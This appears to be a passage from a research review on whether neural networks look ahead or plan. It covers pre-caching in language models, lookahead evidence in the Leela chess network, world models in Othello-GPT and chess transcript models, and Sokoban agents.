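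Real text gave a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter architecture from scratch, on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic network got about 94% of that reduction. It did slightly better than the ordinary network at the start of a text, where there is little earlier computation to use, and worse later on. Helping later positions also reduced the ordinary network's next-token accuracy very little. Wu and colleagues trained another network to predict only the next token while reading the ordinary network's stored activations, and its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

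In Pythia, a family of models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each larger model from the 70-million-parameter one upwards lost more under myopic training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot. But they started this experiment with trained models, which had already learned to rely on whatever they pre-cached, so some of the growing gap may reflect how hard it is to retrain a large model to use a different solution.

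Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so a network that uses those positions for the multiplication must be pre-caching. The ordinary network did better with the longer padding, but the myopic network did worse, with its accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers falling from 39% to 5%.

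### Tracing where a feature came from

The myopia gap describes a whole network, so it can't show which features the network learned because they help predict later tokens. To trace individual features, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient for a feature at a given layer and position into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token through that activation, the pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use it, and the shared part comes from everything else. The shared part matters because the network uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned for one position tends to be computed at others too, even where it's useless.

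They first train a network to the end and find the direction $w$ that represents the feature. Then they repeat the training with the same starting point and the same order of data. At each step they measure how far the feature still is from its final value:

$$R=\tfrac12\left(\langle w,h_\theta\rangle-\langle w,h_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the activation in the network at the current point in training, and $h_{\theta^*}$ is the activation in the fully trained network. The influence of each part of the gradient is the total amount by which it reduces $R$ over training.

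In Othello, some squares do not affect which moves are legal next. The direct influence on the network's representation of these squares was indistinguishable from zero, but the pre-cached and shared influences were positive, so the network learned to represent them anyway.

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. This gap was much larger than in GPT-2, although these models were far smaller. The comparison is rough because the datasets and amounts of training differ, but it doesn't fit the rule that only large models pre-cache. The models learned parts of speech and grammatical roles mainly through direct influence. In the middle layers, pre-cached influence was larger than direct influence for only one kind of feature, a token's position within the full story.

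### Pre-caching is not the same as lookahead

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) treats the pre-caching in Pythia as consistent with evidence that earlier positions encode upcoming tokens. Pre-caching and lookahead can occur together, but neither implies the other. Pre-caching concerns when information becomes useful, while lookahead concerns what the information represents and whether it affects the present choice.

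| Information stored | Helps predict the next token? | Represents a later token? |
|---|---|---|
| $\sin(10x_n)$ in the synthetic task | No | No |
| "Rabbit" at the line break, used only for the last word | No | Yes |
| "Accountant" at "is", just before "an" | Yes | Yes |
| The current word is a noun | Yes | No |

The first two rows are pre-caching, but the sine is only a fact about the present input that the network will need later. Similarly, in another of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, the network had to find which tokens most often followed "A". It helped to pre-cache a fact about the past by marking each token that had an "A" before it. Myopic networks reached only 76% accuracy, compared with 99% or more for ordinary ones.

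The third row is the clearest case of lookahead, but it isn't pre-caching. Anticipating "accountant" helps predict "an", so direct influence could produce the feature without reward from later positions. A network could therefore have a small myopia gap and still look ahead whenever anticipating a later word helps predict the next one.

### Does Gemma 2 support the breadcrumbs explanation?

Retraining a large model to trace its features would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues estimated the balance between pre-cached and direct influence from the finished network. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, removed each one at a position $i$ where it was highly active, and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each following token $j$. The score for a feature $w$ is

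$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A high score means the feature mostly affects later tokens. The highest score, over 13,000, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in code, while a feature for the article "An" scored 0.011.

They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions past the next one, much as Pal and colleagues had done, and checked which features the maps relied on. If pre-caching explains why later tokens can be decoded, features with high $Q$ should matter most to the maps. Instead, $Q$ correlated negatively with a feature's importance to the maps at every distance. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that lookahead in language models comes from similarities between the features needed at different positions, not from implicit planning.

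The result supports breadcrumbs as an explanation of what linear probes usually find in ordinary text. It fits the *Future Lens* results, where later tokens were easiest to decode when the next one was already easy to predict. But the conclusion "not from implicit planning" is too strong. A feature like "accountant" immediately affects "an", which lowers the feature's $Q$, so this method would tend to count the feature as evidence against planning.

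The method could also easily miss rarer kinds of planning. A linear map trained on general text learns whatever helps on average, and few texts depend on a word the model has chosen eight tokens early. The score covers only the ten tokens after a feature's peak, and Rofin and colleagues dropped features that had little effect within that window. A correlation over 14,565 features could be negative even if a few hundred represented planned words. $Q$ is only an approximation to influence near the end of training, and its derivation assumes the model fits its data perfectly.

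### Planning horizons and unused paths

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked how far ahead a network's processing of the prompt reaches, and whether the answer depends on the task. They worried that a probe may learn to do part of the task itself, so they didn't train one to predict later tokens. Instead they trained a compressor that turns all the prompt's activations below the last layer into one of a limited number of codes, and another that does the same for the final activation behind each generated token. They then counted how often the codes occur together and computed their mutual information:

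$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if the prompt's code $A$ reveals nothing about the later code $B$, and it rises as $A$ narrows down $B$.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks. In the first, the networks continued sentences from an artificial grammar. The information about later tokens fell quickly, to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first generated one. In the second, the prompt listed the connections of a random graph, and the networks had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The information stayed high along the whole path. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node than about the first, and they suggest that the networks may work backwards from the goal.

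That is plausible, given the backward chaining that *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* found in a similar network. But the tasks themselves may explain part of the contrast. A list of connections already determines which paths are correct, so even a code that only summarised the prompt could carry information about every node. The start of a sentence leaves many continuations open, and each new word narrows what can follow. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

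They also tested whether the networks represent alternatives. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no intermediate nodes. When a network wrote one correct path, they compared how much the prompt's code revealed about the other correct path and about the decoy. For networks trained on next-token prediction, it revealed 7.6 times as much about the unused correct path as about the decoy in the short version of the task, but only 1.45 times as much in the long version. These networks also solved just 60% of the puzzles in the long version.

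So the networks evidently distinguish correct paths from decoys, at least when the paths are short. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes three ways a signal like this could arise. The activations may encode relations in the environment, such as which nodes connect to which. The network may have computed where each option leads. Or the decoder may have reconstructed the answer from other information. The network would have looked ahead along both paths only in the second case, and even that would not necessarily be search.

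## Does a chess network represent moves it has not yet played?

Claims about lookahead are fairly easy to check in chess, because a strong engine can calculate which moves should come next. Much of the evidence comes from Leela's network, which plays well even without search. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot that used a slightly smaller version of the network, without search, and reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That makes it far stronger than most amateurs, though weaker than the best human players.

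The version they studied has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, with 24 attention heads per layer. The network scores a move using only the final activations at two of its 64 positions, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it lands on. Information from elsewhere on the board can therefore affect the move's score only if it reaches one of those two positions by the end of the last layer.

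The search that Leela learned to imitate starts at the current position and tries out continuations, returning most often to moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the network learns to match each move's share of these visits. If the search tried move $a$ from position $s$ a total of $N(s,a)$ times, the target is

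$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}$$

A second output predicts whether the player will win, draw or lose.

The network could learn to match the search's visits by working out future moves itself, or by learning which features of a position tend to make the search favour a move.

### The knight sacrifice

In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White moves a knight to g6 (column g, row 6), and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. The capture opens the h column, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight's move is a sacrifice, meaning that White gives up a piece to gain something later. The rook's move is the third move because the study counts each side's moves separately.

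Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles where simple rules of thumb would probably fail, because they didn't expect Leela to look ahead in every position. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known principal variation (the best sequence for both sides). They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in that sequence. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the sequence was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

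If Leela represents the follow-up, it would probably store it at the square where the piece will land. To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each board slightly, such as by adding a pawn or moving a piece, so that the right first move became a bad one. They then ran Leela on the original board but patched in one square's activation from the altered board. They looked for alterations that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weak network's, because a new pawn that simply attacks g6 would make almost any network less likely to choose the first move.

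They measured the effect in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right first move. At layer 10, patching the follow-up's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with a demanding baseline, the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any one of 61 other squares, which excluded the altered square and the landing squares of the first move and the follow-up. That effect averaged only 0.55.

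The location of the important information also changes with depth. In the example, the altered square, h6, lies between h4 and Black's king. Patching has the largest effect at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers. One would expect this order if the network detects the change on h6, computes how it affects a rook on h4 and then adjusts its score for the knight's move.

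An attention head in layer 12, L12H12, seems to carry some of this information from h4 to g6. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that controls how much information moves from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. The effect of the single weight is large for one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, but it was smaller in most puzzles, so L12H12 can be only part of the mechanism.

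Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention patterns match the way a knight, a bishop or a rook moves. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece will do after it makes the follow-up move. To test this, they took puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up and blocked information from leaving the square where the piece would land, but only in the heads for that type of piece. They left the link between that square and the piece's current square intact. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other types of piece, or at a random square, had little effect. The general importance of the landing square can't easily explain this result, because the effect depends on which type of piece will land there.

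Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the follow-up would land. It compares the activation $h_y$ at each square $y$ with the activation $h_{t_1}$ at the first move's landing square $t_1$:

$$P(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Here $t_3$ is the follow-up's landing square, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. On puzzles outside its training set, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network was right 15% of the time, so the probe isn't solving the puzzles itself. But the untrained copy is a fairly weak baseline, since any trained chess network would make useful facts about the present board easier for a probe to read.

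Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where that square differs from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter in these puzzles, or that suppressing it doesn't make the first move look any worse. In the published version, they report that their results also hold for the output that predicts who will win.

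### Lookahead or a detector for tactics?

On the forum LessWrong, Jenner and colleagues presented the study as clear evidence that the network considers future moves when choosing the current one. The user p.b. objected that the results fit equally well with a network that has learned to recognise tactics lasting several moves. Such a network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, White covers the king's escape square and a rook can reach the h column. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 to block the check, or a black knight that guards h4.

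This would be the chess version of backward constraint satisfaction, because the network would only be checking a long list of conditions on the present board. Such a network would still need information about h4 and would score the knight's move lower if that information changed, so the patching result doesn't distinguish it from a network that looks ahead.

According to p.b., look-ahead and tactic detection differ in how well the network generalises. Suppose its training data never included a bishop blocking this kind of mate. A network that looks ahead could go through the moves, reach the position with the rook on h4 and find the bishop's reply there. A tactics detector would miss the reply, even if another part of the network had computed that the bishop can reach h6.

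Jenner answered that the two possibilities lie on a continuum. A network might learn the pattern for these exact squares, for their mirror image as well, for any piece that lands on g6, or for any rook mate that a bishop can block. Each version is more general than the one before, and the most general is a search algorithm that needs hardly any stored patterns. Jenner put Leela somewhere in the middle and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But Jenner thought the attention heads suggested that Leela also has machinery for considering future moves, which it uses across many kinds of position.

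This disagreement is partly about what counts as lookahead. If Leela computes what a rook would do on h4 while the rook is still on d4, and the result affects its choice of move, then it is using a representation of a future state, even if it learned to do so only for certain tactics. The experiment with the piece-movement heads is much stronger evidence that Leela does this than the patching is. None of the experiments shows that Leela has a general procedure that would also work on unfamiliar tactics, and testing for one would probably require control over what the network saw in training.

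In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. tested whether Leela predicts a win when it chooses the first move of a mating sequence, as it should if it chose the move by calculating the mate. On 1,895 composed chess problems with a single winning move, Leela chose that move slightly more than half the time. But it gave White only about a 40% chance of winning in the mates it solved, compared with about 30% in those it missed. Longer mates weren't harder for Leela, although they are harder for people and for chess engines that search.

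This is good evidence that Leela can find the first move of a mate without finding the mate, but it is weaker evidence about the positions in the original study. Jenner replied that composed problems are hard enough that many of the correct first moves could be luck, and that the original study had used the weak network to filter out such cases. Jenner nevertheless thought it quite plausible that lookahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

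Longer mates do become harder in more ordinary puzzles. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4, a newer and larger Leela network, without search. It solved 99.6% of Lichess mates in one, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. Both explanations predict this decline, because a detector for tactics will also have been trained on fewer examples of any particular long sequence.

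### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, and each filter limits what the results can show. For example, the probe could reach 92% partly because the opponent's replies were nearly forced. If the opponent had several good replies, the follow-up would depend on which one they chose, and no probe could predict it so reliably.

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves because their methods require a specific line to look for. When Leela fails, it may be representing a mistaken continuation, but there are many of these and no obvious way to tell which one to look for. The restriction is reasonable, but it means the study can't establish how often Leela looks ahead and gets the line wrong.

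The filters also favour sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first move and the opponent's reply land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. When the two squares differ, nearly all the effects are weaker. The result for L12H12 also reverses, so zeroing its other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the one from the follow-up's square. The head may therefore function differently in those puzzles.

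These choices limit how far the findings generalise, but they don't make the effects spurious. The filters used only the networks' move probabilities, and Jenner and colleagues didn't tune the filters on any of the results. But a weak network's failure doesn't prove that a puzzle requires lookahead, because a larger network can also store more patterns.

Puzzles may also be a poor guide to ordinary chess. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained BT4 further in several ways. Training on puzzles alone improved its tactics the most, but lowered its rating in actual play by roughly 260 points. So Leela's strength can't come only from whatever helps it solve puzzles, and evidence of lookahead in hard puzzles doesn't show how much lookahead contributes to a typical game.

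### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, while patching the seventh's had only a small effect. Probes were also less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they did only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. This is reasonable evidence that the fifth move influences Leela's choice, but the evidence for the seventh is weak. Cruz puts the seventh move near the limit of what the network can do.

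The size of the effect depended heavily on where the moves land. Cruz found roughly the same pattern for any run of three consecutive moves that starts and ends with the player:

| Landing squares | Typical case | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| Same, same, different | The opponent captures the player's piece, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| All different | The opponent replies elsewhere | Moderate |
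| Different, then the same twice | The player captures the piece that has just moved | Weak |

The pattern holds for moves one to three and three to five, and less clearly for five to seven. L12H12 shows a similar pattern, and in some longer puzzles it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. This suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different distances, which supports Jenner's side of the argument. But Leela's heads also seem to specialise by type of puzzle. L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, and another head in the same layer matters more in those that don't. In three-move puzzles where the opponent replies elsewhere, no single head has a strong effect. Cruz concedes that the results can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

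The probes also decoded the opponent's moves from the activations with high accuracy, even though patching the squares involved in those moves had little effect on its own. Leela's activations evidently contain this information, but it's unclear how the network uses it.

Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line. Only some 600 of about 4 million puzzles met the requirements, chiefly that Leela should give at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and have a clear continuation for both. When Cruz patched the square where one line's follow-up would land, Leela often became more likely to choose the other line's first move.

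The experiment shows that Leela can represent two follow-ups at once, each supporting its own first move. The result is consistent with Leela comparing the two lines, but it doesn't require any comparison beyond the final scores. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens B's first move automatically strengthens A's.

Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4. They approximated each MLP with a transcoder and each attention part with a comparable sparse model, then removed features one at a time to find which ones affected a given move. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves, and only about 7% of the combined features appeared in both sets. Removing a feature that supported one move also affected later features for that move much more than later features for the other move.

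The Leela networks seem to assess candidate moves largely in parallel and then play the one with the highest score. One could call this a simple form of search, at least when the assessment includes a follow-up move. The tree search that produced Leela's training data does more, because it uses what it finds along one line to decide which line to examine next, and neither study found anything like that inside the network.

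Lin and colleagues also traced the knight sacrifice on g6 through BT4. Features for a rook attack were active at h4, other features represented the pawn's defence of g6, and an attention feature in layer 14 helped carry information about the mate to g6. This supports the original interpretation with a different network and method. It also identifies some of what the activations at h4 represent, which patching can't do. But the analysis covers only one position, and the feature descriptions depend partly on human judgement.

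Some of BT4's features show why the argument about patterns is hard to settle. One marks squares from which an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. Its activity matched that description 98.3% of the time. The feature seems to represent both a fact about the present board and a future threat. A network with many such features could anticipate a good deal without going through the moves one by one.

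If a network went through the moves one by one, longer lines should need more layers, as they do in the small transformer that finds paths through a tree. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which imitates human players at whatever rating the user sets. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the important attention heads deeper into the network for every type of move. Beyond this general shift, the change was about the same for mates in one, two and three, and close to zero for sacrifices. This doesn't support step-by-step lookahead in Maia-3, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because Litman measured how depth changes with skill, not how many layers each line needs.

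### Solutions that the network finds and then loses

Leela doesn't always play a winning move that its earlier layers have found. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's pawn from g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. BT4 could evidently detect the mate, but in the original position other factors outweighed it.

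Sandmann and colleagues showed that similar failures are common in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They adapted the logit lens to this network by switching off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one, which gave a complete set of move probabilities at each layer. The moves chosen before the final layer are sensible enough to play whole games. In a tournament between the layers, the estimated rating rose from 1082 at layer 10 to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

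In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not in Leela's final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as the original study, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move.

With so many layers making different choices, some would pick the right move by luck. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still on top after the last layer's attention part, with only the final MLP left to run. The signs of lookahead were also there:

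- Patching the follow-up's landing square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though a somewhat smaller one than in solved puzzles.
- Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- A probe could find the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The same signals appear in puzzles that Leela gets wrong, which removes one of the doubts about the original study. They also contribute to the right answer in those puzzles. Zeroing that one weight in L12H12 knocked the right move out of first place in 29.9% of the forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed lookahead and the right move ranked first just before the final layer.

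Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides these solutions. The right first move led to a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead. To measure such preferences, they used formulas from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, that score a position for things like king safety. If $c$ is one of these scores and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $\ell$, the preference at that layer is the average change in the score:

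$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the present position and $s_m$ the position after the move. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, and late layers gave more weight to safety.

They then steered the activations at layer 13 so that Leela put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength of the steering. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes of comparable size had much less effect.

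The steering results support the idea that caution is a large part of the problem, but they don't show that the push only uncovers solutions Leela had already found. With the same push, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves far more often than ordinary positions do, so making Leela bolder should help even where it hasn't found the solution.

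When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target does not explain the override. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have been trained to play that move. Most likely, caution works in most of the positions Leela learned from, and the network also applies it in some positions where it is wrong.

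Even if a network represents a winning line, and that representation raises the probability of the right move, we can't predict that the network will play the move without knowing how strongly the rest of the network favours other moves. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead. Miłosz and colleagues found that when BT4 misses the winning move in a puzzle, that move is its second choice 71% of the time.

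## Do networks trained on Othello and Sokoban represent the present board or future ones?

Unlike Leela, Othello-GPT has to work out the position from a list of moves. There is strong evidence that it does, and researchers commonly say it has learned a world model, meaning a representation of the state of whatever produced its input.

Having a world model is different from looking ahead. Let $s_t$ be the board after $t$ moves. A network with a world model represents $s_t$, while a network that looks ahead represents something about $s_{t+1}$ or a later board, and this affects its next move. A world model could help a network look ahead by letting it work out where each move leads from the present board, but some tasks require only the present board.

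### Why legal moves don't require lookahead

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The network was never given the board or the rules, yet on new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

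The network can't have done this by memorising games. Li and colleagues picked one of Othello's four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

Let $L(s_t)$ be the set of legal moves on the present board. If every move is a random choice from this set, the best possible prediction is

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\frac{1}{|L(s_t)|}\quad\text{for each } x_{t+1}\in L(s_t)$$

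and zero for every other move. No later board appears in this formula. A terrible move is as likely as a brilliant one, so a network that worked out the consequences of each move would predict no better than one that didn't.

(Li and colleagues describe their games as a uniform sample of the endings in the game tree. Taken literally, this would make moves with more continuations more likely, and a perfect predictor would have to estimate how many there are. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, who studied the same network, say that each move was a uniform choice among the legal ones.)

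Rofin and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also represents squares that don't affect the next legal moves. The state of those squares is still a fact about the present board, so this is pre-caching without lookahead.

### Reading and editing the present board

Li and colleagues first tried to read the board with linear probes, which misclassified more than 20% of the squares, only slightly fewer than probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. "Mine" means black at one position in the sequence and white at the next, so no fixed direction in the activations stands for black. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.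 This coding suits the task because a single rule for legal moves works for both players.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer, and they could also erase a disc by adding the vector for "empty".

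These edits are very good evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the present board. They aren't evidence of lookahead, because changing $s_t$ immediately changes which moves are legal. A test of lookahead would have to change a represented *future* disc, leave the present board alone, and see whether the next move changes. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped, but this concerns the step from the previous board to the present one, not the step to the next.

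Two broader works also distinguish representing the present state from planning ahead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the term "state-of-the-world understanding" for networks that track how things stand as they change, a category that includes Othello-GPT. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as its best-known example of a world model, but its evidence of planning ahead comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

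### Rules, shortcuts and more models

Othello-GPT may sometimes not need the whole present board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so the network may have simpler rules for that stage. It still uses the board then, since editing its internal representation of the board changed its predicted moves in late positions too.

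Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such rules in individual neurons. They trained small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board state, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. A typical rule might be that one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move.

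Singh and colleagues then removed the neurons for one such pattern at a time. This lowered the network's score for the move by an average of 1.85 when that pattern made the move legal, but by only 0.68 when a different pattern did, over the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block. The rules evidently describe much of what these neurons do. But the trees were given only facts about the present board and the last move, so the method couldn't have detected a neuron that represents a future board. More than half of the layer's neurons remain unexplained, though the network could be as accurate as it is without any of them looking ahead.

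*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks rely on the board when they learn new tasks. Each network was fine-tuned on small datasets in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that generally relied on the board should give the same answer for any two move sequences that lead to the same board, and usually different answers for different boards. In Othello, the networks instead tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. This suggests that what they learned is closely tied to the next move. It doesn't contradict the probing results, since a network can represent the board and still rely on something else when it learns a new task.

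Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the earlier Othello work to seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. They also found that different models' activations matched closely after a linear mapping, with average similarities between 73% and 97% when the mapping was learned without paired examples. They take this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. However, the models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games they still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. The similarity may therefore come partly from simpler facts, such as which squares are next to each other.

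They also asked the models for two moves in a row, as a test of longer-term planning. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, far above the roughly 0.2% expected from two separate moves. But this task doesn't test planning, because the first move is already in the context when the model generates the second, and the model only has to find a legal move on the updated board.

### Models trained on chess transcripts

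Looking ahead doesn't help a network predict random moves, but it might help predict the moves of good players, who choose them for what will come later. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 140,000 championship games. When they changed one disc at a time in each network's representation of the board, the version trained on random games responded mainly to discs that made a move legal, while the championship version responded to many others too. The championship version had evidently learned something about which moves are good. It could have learned this through lookahead, or by learning which features of the present board tend to go with a good move.

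Chess transcripts allow the same kind of study on a larger scale. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used linear probes to read the piece on each square from a network trained only on lists of moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites this work for representations of the board and of the players' strength, and Jenner and colleagues' study of Leela for representations of future moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from 10 million games, also tests whether networks can track the present position.

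These chess networks track even the present position less reliably than Othello-GPT does. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games, and those with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. Balogh and Jelasity then tested the networks against an opponent that picked legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it did so in fewer than 40% of games, but this rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

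Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probes read plays no causal role in most of the networks. In networks trained in the usual way on the largest datasets, an attack aimed at the probe also made them choose illegal moves. Over 80% of these moves were also illegal on the board the probe read, so the probe usually had enough of the board right to rule them out. But their conclusion is stronger than their evidence, because they read the board from the last layer, when the network may already have finished using it. They also didn't test the effect of editing the represented board, which Li and colleagues did in Othello-GPT.

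No published study seems to have tested whether an autoregressive network trained on chess transcripts represents its future moves. The closest work, *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), studied an image generator that solves chess puzzles by drawing its next move. Probes on the generator's activations predicted the opponent's reply and the follow-up move better than probes given a description of the board and the correct first move. This baseline is much more demanding than the untrained network Jenner and colleagues used for Leela, because the rest of a puzzle is easier to guess once the first move is known. Researchers could make the same comparison for a transcript model, but they would still have to edit the represented moves to find out whether the model uses them.

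### Why Sokoban demands foresight

A Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't have to infer the present. But a mistake can be permanent, because the player can push boxes but can't pull them. A box in a corner stays there, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it. Each puzzle has four boxes and four targets, and pushing one box onto its target too early may block the way for another. The agent receives 10 points for finishing and 1 for each box on a target, and it loses 0.1 with every step. Unlike the Othello training, the Sokoban training rewards moves for their consequences.

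Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the agent's memory, the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either answer can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent does in the rest of the puzzle, so they aren't facts about the present board. The probes worked even though each prediction used only the part of the memory that belongs to that square. Together, their predictions form a map of arrows that usually shows routes from boxes to targets.

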